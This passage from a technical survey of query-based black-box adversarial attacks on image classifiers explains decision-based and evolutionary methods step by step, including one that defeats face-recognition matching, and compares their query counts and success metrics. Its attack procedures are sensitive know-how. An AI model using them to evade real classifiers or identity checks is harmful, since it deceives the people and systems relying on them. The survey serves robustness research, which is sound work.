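| Frequency and surrogate | 8% | 32% | 50% | 60% |
| Mask and surrogate | 6% | 26% | 38% | 49% |
| All three | 10% | 48% | 69% | 85% |

At 15,000 queries, smooth noise alone added 24 percentage points and the mask alone added 11. Together they added 47, more than the sum of their separate gains. The surrogate added only 5 points, whether used alone or added to the other two. At 10,000 queries, combining all three did slightly worse than using just smooth noise and the mask.

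A better surrogate can help much more. In a 2018 competition against robust models, with 64 × 64 images and 1,000 queries per image, smooth noise reduced the median distance from 20.2 to 15.1. Adding gradients from two surrogates, one trained on adversarial examples, reduced it further to 9.5. The entry took second place among targeted attacks.

Unlike PPBA's weights, none of these biases records which directions worked before. Brunner and colleagues also dropped the original rule for adjusting step sizes because its success statistics were too noisy with fewer than 15,000 queries. Their version shrinks both steps as consecutive failures accumulate and restores them after a success or 50 failures in a row.

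### HopSkipJump: the boundary's normal from labels

The Boundary Attack discards a failed sideways step, although the failure shows which side of the boundary that direction leads to. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use failures as well as successes to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the region of errors. Their attack repeats three steps:

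1. Search by repeated halving along the line between the current image and the original until the image lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Query $B$ small random changes $u_i$ around this point. Set $\phi_i=1$ if the classifier errs and $\phi_i=-1$ if it doesn't, and estimate the normal as $\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)\,u_i$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $\phi_i$.
3. Move along the estimate. The first trial step in iteration $t$ has length $D/\sqrt t$, and the attack halves it until the classifier errs.

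The first iteration uses 100 random changes, and the number grows with $\sqrt t$. Subtracting the average corrects for a point slightly off the boundary, where one label is more common than the other. Close to the boundary, about half of these queries return the original label, which matters if the target flags such queries and reacts to them.

Labels give a surprisingly good estimate. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derive the accuracy of an estimator that adds up orthogonal random directions using only the signs of their slopes. With $q$ directions in $d$ dimensions, its average squared cosine with the true gradient is

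$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2]=\frac1d\left(\frac2\pi(q-1)+1\right).$$

The same formula describes HopSkipJump's estimate at a point exactly on a flat boundary, if the directions are orthogonal. With exact slopes, the squared cosine would be $q/d$, so knowing only the signs reduces it by about 36%. For 100 directions and an input of 150,528 numbers, the typical cosine falls from 0.026 to 0.021. Much of the handicap of label-only access must therefore come from having to start far from the original and use queries to return to the boundary.

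Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images. The table shows the median distance from the original after a given number of queries.

| Goal and norm | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, l2 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Untargeted, l2 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted, l2 | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
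| Targeted, l2 | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Untargeted, l∞ | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| Untargeted, l∞ | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

In the untargeted l2 test, HopSkipJump got closer to the original image in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. The l∞ comparison is less fair, because the Boundary Attack minimises only the l2 distance. HopSkipJump can also send the queries of step 2 all at once, whereas each Boundary Attack move depends on the result of the previous query.

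### Searching over directions: RayS and ADBA

An attack can also search over directions from the original image. Each direction has a distance at which the label first changes, and the best direction has the shortest.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, since successful l∞ perturbations tend to lie at the corners of the bound. It begins with +1 everywhere and flips the sign of one block of entries at a time, first treating the image as a single block and then dividing it into two, four, eight and so on. For each flipped direction, it makes one query at the best radius found so far. If the classifier gives the correct label there, RayS discards the direction, so most poor directions require only one query. Otherwise, it uses binary search to find the new, smaller radius.

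Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, put that search at about 10 queries for a precision of 0.001. Their attack avoids the search because it can find the better of two directions without knowing either radius exactly. ADBA flips two different blocks to make two candidate directions, then queries both at the same radius. If only one fools the classifier, that direction has the smaller radius, so ADBA chooses it.

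Suppose the best radius so far is 0.10, and the two candidates' true radii are 0.07 and 0.04. Both fool the classifier at 0.10, so ADBA tests both at 0.05. The first fails and the second succeeds, so ADBA keeps the second and records its radius as 0.05, although the true value is 0.04. The comparison takes four queries.

Four is also the theoretical average. Treat the two radii as independent draws from the same distribution, and let $a$ be the probability that a radius lies below the test value. The test separates the candidates if one radius lies below it and the other above, which has probability $2a(1-a)$. This is largest at the median, where $a=1/2$ and the probability is also 1/2. If both radii turn out to lie on the same side, the attack repeats the test at the median of the remaining range. The expected number of tests is then

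$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}n\left(\tfrac12\right)^n=2,$$

and each test takes two queries. The version called ADBA-md picks the test values from a fitted distribution of radii instead of halving the range.

In experiments, ADBA-md averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per iteration and plain ADBA 4.3 to 4.8. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the derivation, but these averages combine different cases. Every iteration starts by testing both candidates at the current best radius, not at a median. If neither works, the attack drops both after those two queries. If both work, the derivation predicts about four more queries, or about six in total.

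Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images per model under an l∞ bound of 0.05, with a budget of 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.3% of images with a mean of 686 queries per successful attack, and RayS succeeded on 98.8% with a mean of 1,244. On the transformer ViT-B/32, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.8% with a mean of 652, and RayS on 98.8% with a mean of 1,005. Both attacks are untargeted and try their blocks in a fixed order, so they are not random walks.

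In the same comparison, HopSkipJump succeeded in only 12.7% of attacks on ResNet-50. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' test, where its median l∞ distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so at least half of the attacks were already within a bound of 0.05. The two tests used different images and possibly different model weights, but a gap this large suggests a difference in settings, such as running the l2 version of HopSkipJump. The comparison with RayS is more informative because RayS and ADBA search the same set of directions.

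### Surrogates and momentum since 2025

Other attacks search over continuous directions by estimating how the radius changes as the direction turns. Sign-OPT (2020) turns the direction slightly and makes one query at the old radius. If the classifier gives the correct label, the new direction has a larger radius. One query therefore gives the sign of the slope, instead of the two binary searches a finite difference would need.

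Ma and colleagues add surrogate models to this method in Prior-OPT:

1. On the surrogate, find the radius at which the label changes along the current direction, and compute how the surrogate's margin there depends on the direction. This gives a guess at the radius's gradient without querying the target.
2. Draw random directions perpendicular to this guess, get the sign of each slope with one query, and combine them into a single direction.
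3. Measure the actual slopes along the guess and the combined direction on the target, using binary searches.
4. Add the two directions in proportion to their slopes and use the result to update the search direction.

Step 3 gives a poor surrogate little weight. Let α be the cosine between the surrogate's guess and the true gradient. The average squared cosine of the final estimate is

$$\alpha^2+\frac{1-\alpha^2}{d-1}\left(\frac2\pi(q-2)+1\right).$$

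For $q=200$ and $d=150{,}528$, a surrogate with $\alpha=0.1$ raises the typical cosine from 0.029 to 0.104. The formula does not count the queries used by the binary searches.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) adds momentum to ray search. Its method, ARS-OPT, keeps a second direction that accumulates earlier updates. It estimates the gradient at a point between this direction and the current one, then updates both. ARS-OPT uses no surrogates, but a variant, PARS-OPT, adds them as Prior-OPT does. Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of iterations, but only for an idealised algorithm and assuming that the radius is a smooth, convex function of the direction.

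The next table gives mean l2 distances in Xu and colleagues' untargeted tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. "Reduced space" means the attack draws its random directions from fewer dimensions (56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 for ARS-OPT). QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that also draws from a reduced space.

| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
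|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| QEBA, reduced space | 0 | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT, reduced space | 0 | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| Prior-OPT | 1 | 18.13 | 4.03 | 39.45 | 9.62 |
| Prior-OPT | 2 | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT | 1 | 14.02 | 3.82 | 29.26 | 5.01 |
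| PARS-OPT | 2 | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone had mixed results. At 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT's distance was 27% smaller than Sign-OPT's on Swin, a transformer, but 6% larger on Inception-v4. As with score-based attacks, the choice of search space mattered more than refining the optimiser. Reducing the search space cut ARS-OPT's distance by 58% on Inception-v4 and 45% on Swin.

A surrogate helped more when it matched the target more closely. On Swin, a ResNet-50 surrogate barely improved Prior-OPT over Sign-OPT, but adding ConViT, a transformer, halved the distance. In Ma and colleagues' tests on ViT, another transformer, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 alone did worse than Sign-OPT, reaching a distance of 5.20 against 4.57 after 10,000 queries. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT in the reduced space achieved the best results on both models in the table without a surrogate,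 with distances of 7.38 on Inception-v4 and 3.79 on Swin.

These tests also include the Adaptive History-driven Attack, from 2021, which uses earlier replies to choose its random steps. This makes it the decision-based attack most similar to weighted sampling. After 20,000 queries in targeted attacks, it did better than QEBA on Inception-v4 (8.12 compared with 9.25) but worse on Swin (13.72 compared with 8.91). In untargeted attacks, it did worse than QEBA on both models. The two attacks differ in more than their use of history, so these results don't isolate the effect of learning from it.

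### From distance to success at a fixed bound

Most of these papers report the distance reached after a stated number of queries, because the attacks start from an image that is already misclassified. Success can be defined only after the evaluator sets a maximum acceptable distance. A plot of distance against queries shows progress at every query budget without requiring that threshold.

A tester with a fixed bound ε needs the distances for individual images. Let $D_i(q)$ be the smallest distance that the attack has found for image $i$ in its first $q$ queries, including those spent finding a starting image. The success rate is

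$$S(q,\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of images with }D_i(q)\le\varepsilon}{\text{number of images attacked}},$$

and the query count for image $i$ is the first $q$ at which $D_i(q)\le\varepsilon$. Plotting $S$ against $q$ gives the same success curve as for a score-based attack.

A published median gives only part of this curve. At least half of the attacks have succeeded if the median distance is at most ε, and no more than half have if it is larger. HopSkipJump's untargeted l∞ median was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000, so at ε = 0.05 no more than half of its attacks had succeeded by 1,000 queries and at least half had by 5,000.

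The mean distance is an even weaker guide to the success rate. An attack with final distances of 2, 2, 2 and 30 has a mean of 9, and one with distances of 6, 6, 6 and 6 has a mean of 6, but at ε = 5 the first succeeds on three images and the second on none. A mean guarantees only a success rate of at least $1-\text{mean}/\varepsilon$, so a mean of 8 and a bound of 16 guarantee 50%. Xu and colleagues report both measures for attacks on CLIP, a model trained on images and text. With two surrogates and 4,000 queries, PARS-OPT had a lower mean distance than Prior-OPT (12.25 against 12.66) but also a slightly lower success rate (65.1% against 65.6%).

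The bound must also use the same norm as the distances. Brunner and colleagues' limit of 25.89 is $0.05\sqrt d$, the l2 norm of a change of 0.05 in every value of a 299 × 299 image. An attack can stay within this limit and still exceed the l∞ bound of 0.05. The 2025 and 2026 papers count an l2 attack as successful if its distance is below $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$, which is about 12.3 for a 224 × 224 image and 16.4 for a 299 × 299 one. These limits are two to three times the l2 bound of 5 used for PPBA, so the success rates are not comparable.

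Robust accuracy equals the model's original accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack's success rate. If a model classifies 80% of images correctly and the attack succeeds on 60% of those, its robust accuracy at that perturbation bound and query budget is 32%.

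## Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search usually keeps several candidate images, called a population, and builds new ones from those that work best, whereas most of the searches described so far change a single image step by step. Each round is called a generation. The attacker ranks the candidates by fitness, which corresponds to the loss with its sign reversed.

### GenAttack: six candidates at a time

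*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks under an l∞ bound. The fitness of an image is $\log f_t-\log\sum_{k\neq t}f_k$, where $t$ is the target class. The population starts as six copies of the original image, each with different random noise, and every generation repeats these steps:

1. **Evaluation.** Query the new candidates, and stop if the classifier assigns the fittest to class $t$.
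2. **Elitism.** Copy the fittest candidate, the elite, into the next generation unchanged.
3. **Selection.** For each of the other five places, draw two parents with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{fitness}/\tau}$. A smaller τ favours the fittest more strongly.
4. **Crossover.** Build a child by taking each value at random from one parent or the other.
5. **Mutation.** Add random noise to some of the child's values and clip the result to the bound.

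Here is an invented generation with τ = 1:

| Candidate | Fitness | Chance of selection per draw |
|---|---|---|
| A (elite) | −2.0 | 37% |
| B | −2.4 | 25% |
| C | −3.0 | 13% |
| D | −3.1 | 12% |
| E | −3.5 | 8% |
| F | −4.0 | 5% |

The first generation uses six queries. Each later generation uses five, because the attacker already has the elite's fitness, so $g$ generations use $5g+1$ queries. A budget of 10,000 queries therefore allows 1,999 generations, or 1,666 if the code queries the elite again in each generation.

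The paper's crossover formula takes a share $\text{fitness}_1/(\text{fitness}_1+\text{fitness}_2)$ of the child's values from the first parent. Fitness is never positive before the attack succeeds, so the formula favors the less fit parent. With fitnesses of −2 and −4, for example, the fitter parent would contribute only a third of the values. Using the parents' selection probabilities instead avoids this problem.

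Alzantot and colleagues used GenAttack against Inception-v3 on 100 ImageNet images, with random target classes, a perturbation bound of 0.05 and a limit of one million queries. It succeeded on every image, with a median of 11,081 queries. GenAttack searched a small grid and enlarged the result by interpolation, and it reduced the mutations whenever progress stalled. Without these two features, it still succeeded on every image, but the median rose to 97,493 queries.

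The benefit of crossover and selection is less clear. Alzantot and colleagues reported a median of 14,737 queries for NES, and by that figure GenAttack needs 25% fewer. But Ilyas and colleagues had reported a median of 11,550 for NES under the same bound, without reducing the search space. The two medians come from different images, so they are not strictly comparable, but they give little evidence that crossover and selection save queries.

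A larger population explores more per generation, but in a test on 20 images, larger populations needed more queries despite needing fewer generations, so Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six. Noisy targets require still more queries. Against a defence that randomly drops pixels and reconstructs the image, they averaged the results of 32 queries for each candidate, or 192 queries for six candidates. The attack on this defence succeeded 70% of the time on CIFAR-10, with a median of about 188,000 queries.

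### Differential evolution: changing one pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for a single pixel whose colour, if changed, would fool the classifier. A candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. Their method, differential evolution, makes a child from three randomly chosen candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$:

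$$\text{child}=a+0.5\,(b-c).$$

(The paper prints a plus sign between $b$ and $c$, but the usual formula, which it says it uses, has a minus.) The difference $b-c$ sets the size of the mutation, so mutations become smaller as the population gathers in one region. Each child competes only with the parent at the same place in the list, and the fitter one survives, which keeps the population diverse. The attack uses no crossover.

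With 400 candidates and up to 100 generations, one attack can make 40,400 queries, including 400 for the initial population. A budget of 10,000 queries would run out after the initial population and 24 generations. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers, attacks averaged 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations, or 31 to 50 generations.

A much simpler search would use fewer queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so trying the eight extreme colours at every pixel takes 8,192 queries. This search would miss attacks that succeed only with an intermediate colour, but it is a baseline that a one-pixel attack ought to beat.

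Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with random one-pixel changes. The evolutionary attack succeeded on 64% to 73% of images and the random one on 16% to 50%. They write that both used 80,000 evaluations, but they also describe the random search as 100 tries per image, so it may have had far fewer evaluations. Both sets of rates come from a noisy version of CIFAR-10 and include images that the classifiers already got wrong. Differential evolution succeeded on 23% to 35% of correctly classified images from the original test set, when run with a smaller population and fewer generations.

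### One parent and one child

With one parent and one child, evolutionary search becomes a (1+1) evolution strategy. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, describe this strategy as perturbing the current candidate at random and replacing it if the new one is better, which is the same procedure as random search. Square Attack is a (1+1) strategy whose mutations are squares, and PPBA is one that adapts its mutation probabilities. Random search and evolutionary search therefore differ by degree, in how many candidates they keep, whether they combine them, and how much they learn about good steps.

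Many (1+1) strategies also adapt their step size. *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) uses a version that doubles the step after a success and divides it by $2^{1/4}$ after a failure. Four failures cancel one success, so the step size is stable when one proposal in five succeeds. Square Attack instead shrinks its squares on a schedule, regardless of how many proposals succeed.

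### CMA-ES: learning which dimensions move together

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution and updates that distribution after every generation. The distribution has a centre $m$, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix $C$, which describes how much candidates vary in each dimension and which dimensions vary together.

1. Draw a set of candidates around $m$ and query each one.
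2. Rank them, keep the best few, and calculate each one's step from the old centre, $y_i=(x_i-m)/\sigma$.
3. Move $m$ to a weighted average of the best candidates.
4. Update the covariance matrix and the step size, then return to step 1.

Leaving out a term for the recent path of the centre, the covariance update is

$$C\leftarrow(1-c)\,C+c\sum_i w_i\,y_iy_i^\top ,$$

where $c$ is a learning rate and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1.

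Suppose the loss falls when two tiles both brighten or both darken, but not when they move in opposite directions. The successful steps are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often. PPBA's per-dimension weights would learn nothing, because for each tile, brightening works as often as darkening. In CMA-ES, both steps have the same product:

$$yy^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from the identity matrix with $c=0.2$, one update raises the correlation between the tiles from 0 to 0.2, so the next candidate has a 56% chance of moving them in the same direction. After ten such updates, the chance is 85%. A step and its reverse have the same effect on $C$, so CMA-ES can favour one over the other only by moving its centre. PPBA instead records the better direction for each dimension in its weights.

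The covariance matrix in CMA-ES takes a lot of memory because it stores $d^2$ numbers for $d$ dimensions. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is 22.7 billion numbers, or 181 GB at eight bytes each. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) left CMA-ES out of its ImageNet comparison because the program required 165 GB of memory per iteration.

Building a useful matrix also takes queries. Each candidate tests one direction, so after 630 queries in a space of 7,500 dimensions, the matrix can contain information about at most 630 directions. With so few queries, much of the progress probably comes from moving the centre and adapting the step size.

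The diagonal form of CMA-ES keeps only one variance per dimension, so its memory grows with $d$ instead of $d^2$. It can learn that some tiles should move further than others, but it would learn nothing from the two tiles in the example.

### Diagonal CMA-ES in face recognition

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, used this form with one parent and one child in a decision-based attack. The attack repeats these steps:

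1. Draw a random step in a space of 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075 dimensions, using the learned variances.
2. Keep only a twentieth of its coordinates, favouring those with large variances, and set the rest to zero.
3. Enlarge the step to the size of the image and add a small move towards the original. Without this move, almost no random step would reduce the distance.
4. Query the result, and accept it if it is closer to the original and still fools the system.
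5. After a success, increase the variances of coordinates that moved far in recent successful steps.

A failed step leaves the variances unchanged, whereas PPBA also learns from failed steps. The attack uses the same one-in-five rule to adjust how far each step moves towards the original.

Dong and colleagues used 500 pairs of face images from a public dataset to measure each part's effect. Each pair showed the same person, and the attack had to stop three systems from matching the two photographs. The table gives the mean squared change per value, in units of $10^{-5}$, after 10,000 queries. The last row comes from their main experiment, and the other rows appear to come from searches over all 37,632 values of the image.

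| Version | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed variances, all coordinates | 26 | 25 | 42 |
| Learned variances, all coordinates | 24 | 23 | 38 |
| Learned variances, coordinates chosen evenly | 20 | 19 | 30 |
| Learned variances, coordinates chosen by variance | 17 | 16 | 26 |
| The same in 6,075 dimensions | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

Learning the variances reduced the squared change by 8% to 10%, and using them to choose coordinates reduced it by another 13% to 16%. Shrinking the search space reduced it by a factor of about five. As with PPBA, the choice of search space mattered much more than learning from past successes.

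At this budget, the full attack did far better than the Boundary Attack on SphereFace, with a squared change of 3.4 against 70. By 100,000 queries the figures were 1.3 and 1.9, so the evolutionary attack's main advantage was reaching a small change in fewer queries.

### Which strategies worked on Inception-v3

Meunier and colleagues tested several optimisers on 10,000 ImageNet images, with an l∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. They divided each image into tiles, presumably 30 or 50 per side, which gives 2,700 or 7,500 dimensions. The search could choose any real number $z$ for each tile, and the attack changed the tile by $\varepsilon\tanh(z)$. The means cover only successful attacks, and the capped means are calculated from the other columns.

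| Optimiser | Tiles | Mean | Median | Success rate | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (1+1) | 30 | 466 | 60 | 95.2% | 924 |
| Cauchy (1+1) | 50 | 510 | 63 | 97.3% | 766 |
| Diagonal CMA | 50 | 623 | 191 | 98.7% | 745 |
| CMA | 50 | 630 | 259 | 99.2% | 705 |
| Diagonal CMA, changes of ±ε only | 30 | 424 | 20 | 97.7% | 644 |
| Gaussian (1+1) | 50 | 661 | 66 | 92.8% | 1,333 |
| Differential evolution | 30 | 756 | 159 | 78.8% | 2,716 |
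| Random sampling, fixed centre | 30 | 568 | 6 | 37.9% | 6,425 |
| Powell's method | 30 | 4,889 | 5,332 | 14.4% | 9,264 |

The Cauchy (1+1) strategy with 30 tiles needed few queries on easy images but failed on six times as many images as CMA with 50 tiles. Its low median query count partly reflects the classifier's vulnerability to tiled noise. Random sampling around a fixed centre fooled the classifier on more than a third of images, with a median of six queries.

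The Cauchy distribution resembles a Gaussian but produces extreme values much more often. This matters because the best changes usually lie at $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, and $\tanh(z)$ reaches ±1 only as $z$ goes to infinity. At the initial step size, about 20% of Cauchy draws land within half a percent of the bound, compared with 0.3% of Gaussian draws. Meunier and colleagues suggest that differential evolution and the Gaussian (1+1) strategy did worse because they converge slowly when the optimum is at infinity.

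Powell's method failed instead because its initial phase takes queries in proportion to the number of dimensions, which uses up much of the budget before the search gets going. Three other classical optimisers, Newuoa, SQP and Cobyla, have the same problem, and Meunier and colleagues report very poor results for them on a smaller set of images.

The ranking of the successful strategies depends on the loss. The table uses cross-entropy. With a margin loss and 50 tiles, the Cauchy strategy succeeded on 98.8% of images with a mean of 347 queries, and CMA succeeded on 99.4% with a mean of 491. The capped means become about 463 and 548, which reverses the order in the table.

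CMA had a clearer advantage in targeted attacks with 50 tiles and a limit of 100,000 queries. It succeeded on all 1,000 images with a mean of 6,662 queries, while diagonal CMA succeeded on 94.0% and the Cauchy strategy on 83.2%. Meunier and colleagues note that full CMA took much longer to run.

### When a population is worth its queries

For an easy untargeted attack, a population has little advantage over a well-designed (1+1) strategy. It is more useful in a long, difficult search over at most a few thousand dimensions, where CMA-ES can run for enough iterations to adapt its covariance matrix and the matrix fits in memory. A population also suits a target that accepts many queries at once, since the attacker can send a whole generation together.

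*Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025) reports that CMA-ES alone did not find a satisfactory adversarial example on an ImageNet model. But it made fast early progress, so it worked well as the first stage of a method that learns the gradient.

Roith and colleagues tested consensus-based optimisation, which pulls a population of candidates towards their average, weighted in favour of the fitter ones, and adds noise to keep exploring. In the September 2026 version of their paper, it outperformed NES and other comparable methods in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and untargeted attacks on ImageNet. It did worst in targeted attacks on ImageNet, so keeping a population doesn't guarantee an advantage on hard problems.

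A common argument for populations is that a single search may get stuck in a poor local optimum. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, looked for such optima by running a local search from many random seeds. The search changed random pixels until the classifier erred, then reduced each change as far as possible. Different seeds produced different perturbations, so they conclude that the problem has many local optima. But the result of this search depends on which pixels it happens to change first, so it would also vary on a linear classifier, where the smallest successful change in l2 norm is unique. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that attackers need a population to escape local optima.

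In their own tests, each optimiser had 500 candidates and up to 500 iterations, or about 250,000 queries per attack. On CIFAR-10, every method they tried still failed almost always at an l∞ bound of 0.01, while most methods succeeded on the majority of images at 0.1.

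## Counting and summarising queries

A published query count depends on what counts as a query, which images the evaluation includes and how it treats failures. Different choices can reverse the ranking of two attacks, even for the same runs.

### What to count

A query counts towards the total whether or not the attack keeps the result, so a limit on iterations can allow a larger number of queries. Guo and colleagues stopped untargeted SimBA attacks after 10,000 iterations, but an iteration takes two queries when the first trial fails, so their limit allowed up to 20,000 queries.

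Every sample in an NES estimate counts as a query, and so does any check of whether the updated image fools the classifier. NES's median of 11,550 queries in Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attacks is exactly 231 steps of 50 queries, so it doesn't include such checks. Counting one check per step would add only 2% to the NES total, but it would add 50% for Bandits, which updates the image after every two queries.

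*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) presents SWITCH, an attack whose algorithm explicitly includes the queries that check each move. SWITCH moves the image along a surrogate's gradient and queries the result. If the loss gets worse, it also tries the opposite direction. A variant, SWITCH-RGF, estimates the gradient from random directions when neither move helps. With 50 random directions, such an iteration uses 53 queries: two for the surrogate's direction and its opposite, 50 for the estimate and one for the updated image.

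Every image sent to the model counts as a query, even if many are sent in one call or the same image is sent repeatedly to average out noise. Queries from restarts also count. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image on two robust MNIST models, with up to 20,000 queries per run, and counted the attack as successful if any run fooled the model. This allowed up to a million queries per image.

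Counting a query on the original image matters only when the query totals are very small. SimBA and SWITCH make this query to get a starting score, while Square Attack starts by querying its striped image. Square Attack's median query count on VGG-16 under l∞ was 1, so the stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images.

### Which images to include

An image that the classifier already gets wrong needs no attack, and counting it as a success raises the success rate and lowers the average query count. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and an attack fools it on 40 of those 80, a success rate of 50%, with a mean of 500 queries per success. If the evaluation also counts the other 20 images as successes after one query each, the success rate rises to 60% and the mean falls to 334.

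Guo et al. and Andriushchenko et al. exclude images that the target network already misclassifies. Li et al. sample 1,000 images, one from each class, and don't mention excluding any. Ma et al. select images that an Inception-v3 network classifies correctly but then attack other networks, which may misclassify some of them.

A mistake in selecting test images can distort the results. The Bandits code selected images without standardising them (shifting and scaling the pixel values as the classifier expects), so it kept those that the classifier got right on wrongly prepared inputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed this and reran the attack. Its failure rate under the l2 bound fell from the published 15.5% to 9.8% on Inception-v3, and from 17.2% to 10.2% on VGG-16. Some of Bandits' apparent weakness on VGG-16 therefore probably came from this bug rather than from poorly chosen attack settings.

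The definition of success also varies. *Back in Black* (2021) classifies published success rates by whether an attack must cause a misclassification, stay within a query limit and stay within a perturbation limit. It cites success rates on Inception-v3 of 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM. These rates are comparable only if both attacks had to meet the same conditions.

### The measures

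Let $T_i$ be the number of queries that the attack has used when it first succeeds on image $i$, with $T_i=\infty$ if it never does. For a decision-based attack, success means reaching a distance within the bound. With $n$ images and a budget $Q$, the success curve is

$$S(q)=\frac{\text{number of images with }T_i\le q}{n},$$

and the success rate is its value at the budget, $S(Q)$. The mean and median on successes use only the images with $T_i\le Q$. The capped mean uses every image and counts each failure as $Q$:

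$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(T_i,Q)=S(Q)\,M+\big(1-S(Q)\big)\,Q,$$

where $M$ is the mean on successes. This formula lets a reader calculate the capped mean from any paper that reports the success rate, the mean on successes and the budget.

Query counts usually have a long tail, because a few difficult images take far more queries than the rest. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer the median, noting that the mean for SimBA's cosine version was more than twice the median. A median over successes still ignores failures, but a median over all images includes them by ranking every failure above every success. This second median is the number of queries at which the success curve reaches 50%. If the attack succeeds on fewer than half of the images, a paper can report only that this median exceeds $Q$.

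### Why the area and the capped mean are equivalent

The area under the success curve up to $Q$ contains the same information as the capped mean. An image that succeeds after $T_i$ queries adds nothing to the curve before that point and $1/n$ to its height from there to $Q$. It therefore adds $(Q-T_i)/n$ to the area, while a failure adds nothing. Summing over all images gives

$$\int_0^Q S(q)\,dq=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Q-\min(T_i,Q)\big)=Q-C .$$

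A larger area always means a smaller capped mean, so a paper that reports both gives the same result twice. Readers can still use one figure to check the other.

On ResNet-50 under the l2 bound, PPBA succeeded on 84.8% of images within a budget of 2,000 queries, and the successful attacks used a mean of 430. The capped mean, which counts each failure as 2,000 queries, should therefore be $0.848\times430+0.152\times2{,}000\approx669$. Li and colleagues report 668. Subtracting their figure from the budget gives an area under the success-rate curve of about 1,332, and they report 1,331.

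SimBA's row fits less well. Its success rate of 87.0% and mean of 604 give a capped mean of about 785 and an area of 1,215. The published area is 1,214, but the published capped mean is 779. The capped mean could be lower if SimBA's failed runs stopped slightly short of 2,000 queries and the average used their actual counts.

The areas for NES under l∞ are too large by 35 queries on ResNet-50 and 39 on VGG-16, or about 50 per success. NES checks for success only at the end of each step, and the settings from the Bandits paper use 100 samples per step under this bound. Joining points 100 queries apart with straight lines would add half a step, or 50 queries, per success, which matches the error. Drawing the curve as a staircase avoids this error.

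*CGBA* (2023), which describes a decision-based attack, instead uses "AUC" for the area under a plot of median l2 distance against queries, so a lower AUC is better.

### A better attack with a worse mean

Suppose two attacks run on the same ten images with $Q=1{,}000$. Attack A succeeds on six of them after 100 queries each. Attack B succeeds on the same six after 80 queries each and on three more after 900 each. Both fail on the last image.

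| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Mean on successes | 100 | 353 |
| Median on successes | 100 | 80 |
| Mean on images both solved | 100 | 80 |
| Capped mean | 460 | 418 |
| Area under the success curve | 540 | 582 |

B does at least as well as A on every image, yet its mean query count over successes is three and a half times as high because it includes three difficult images that only B solved. The capped mean ranks the attacks correctly, since an attack that never uses more queries than another on any image cannot have a higher capped mean.

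Three versions of SWITCH show the same effect on real data. Ma and colleagues used them to attack PyramidNet-272, a CIFAR-10 classifier, under an l2 bound of 1.0 with a budget of 10,000 queries. The simplest version follows the surrogate's gradient whether or not it helps. The capped means are calculated from the other two columns.

| Version | Success rate | Mean on successes | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|
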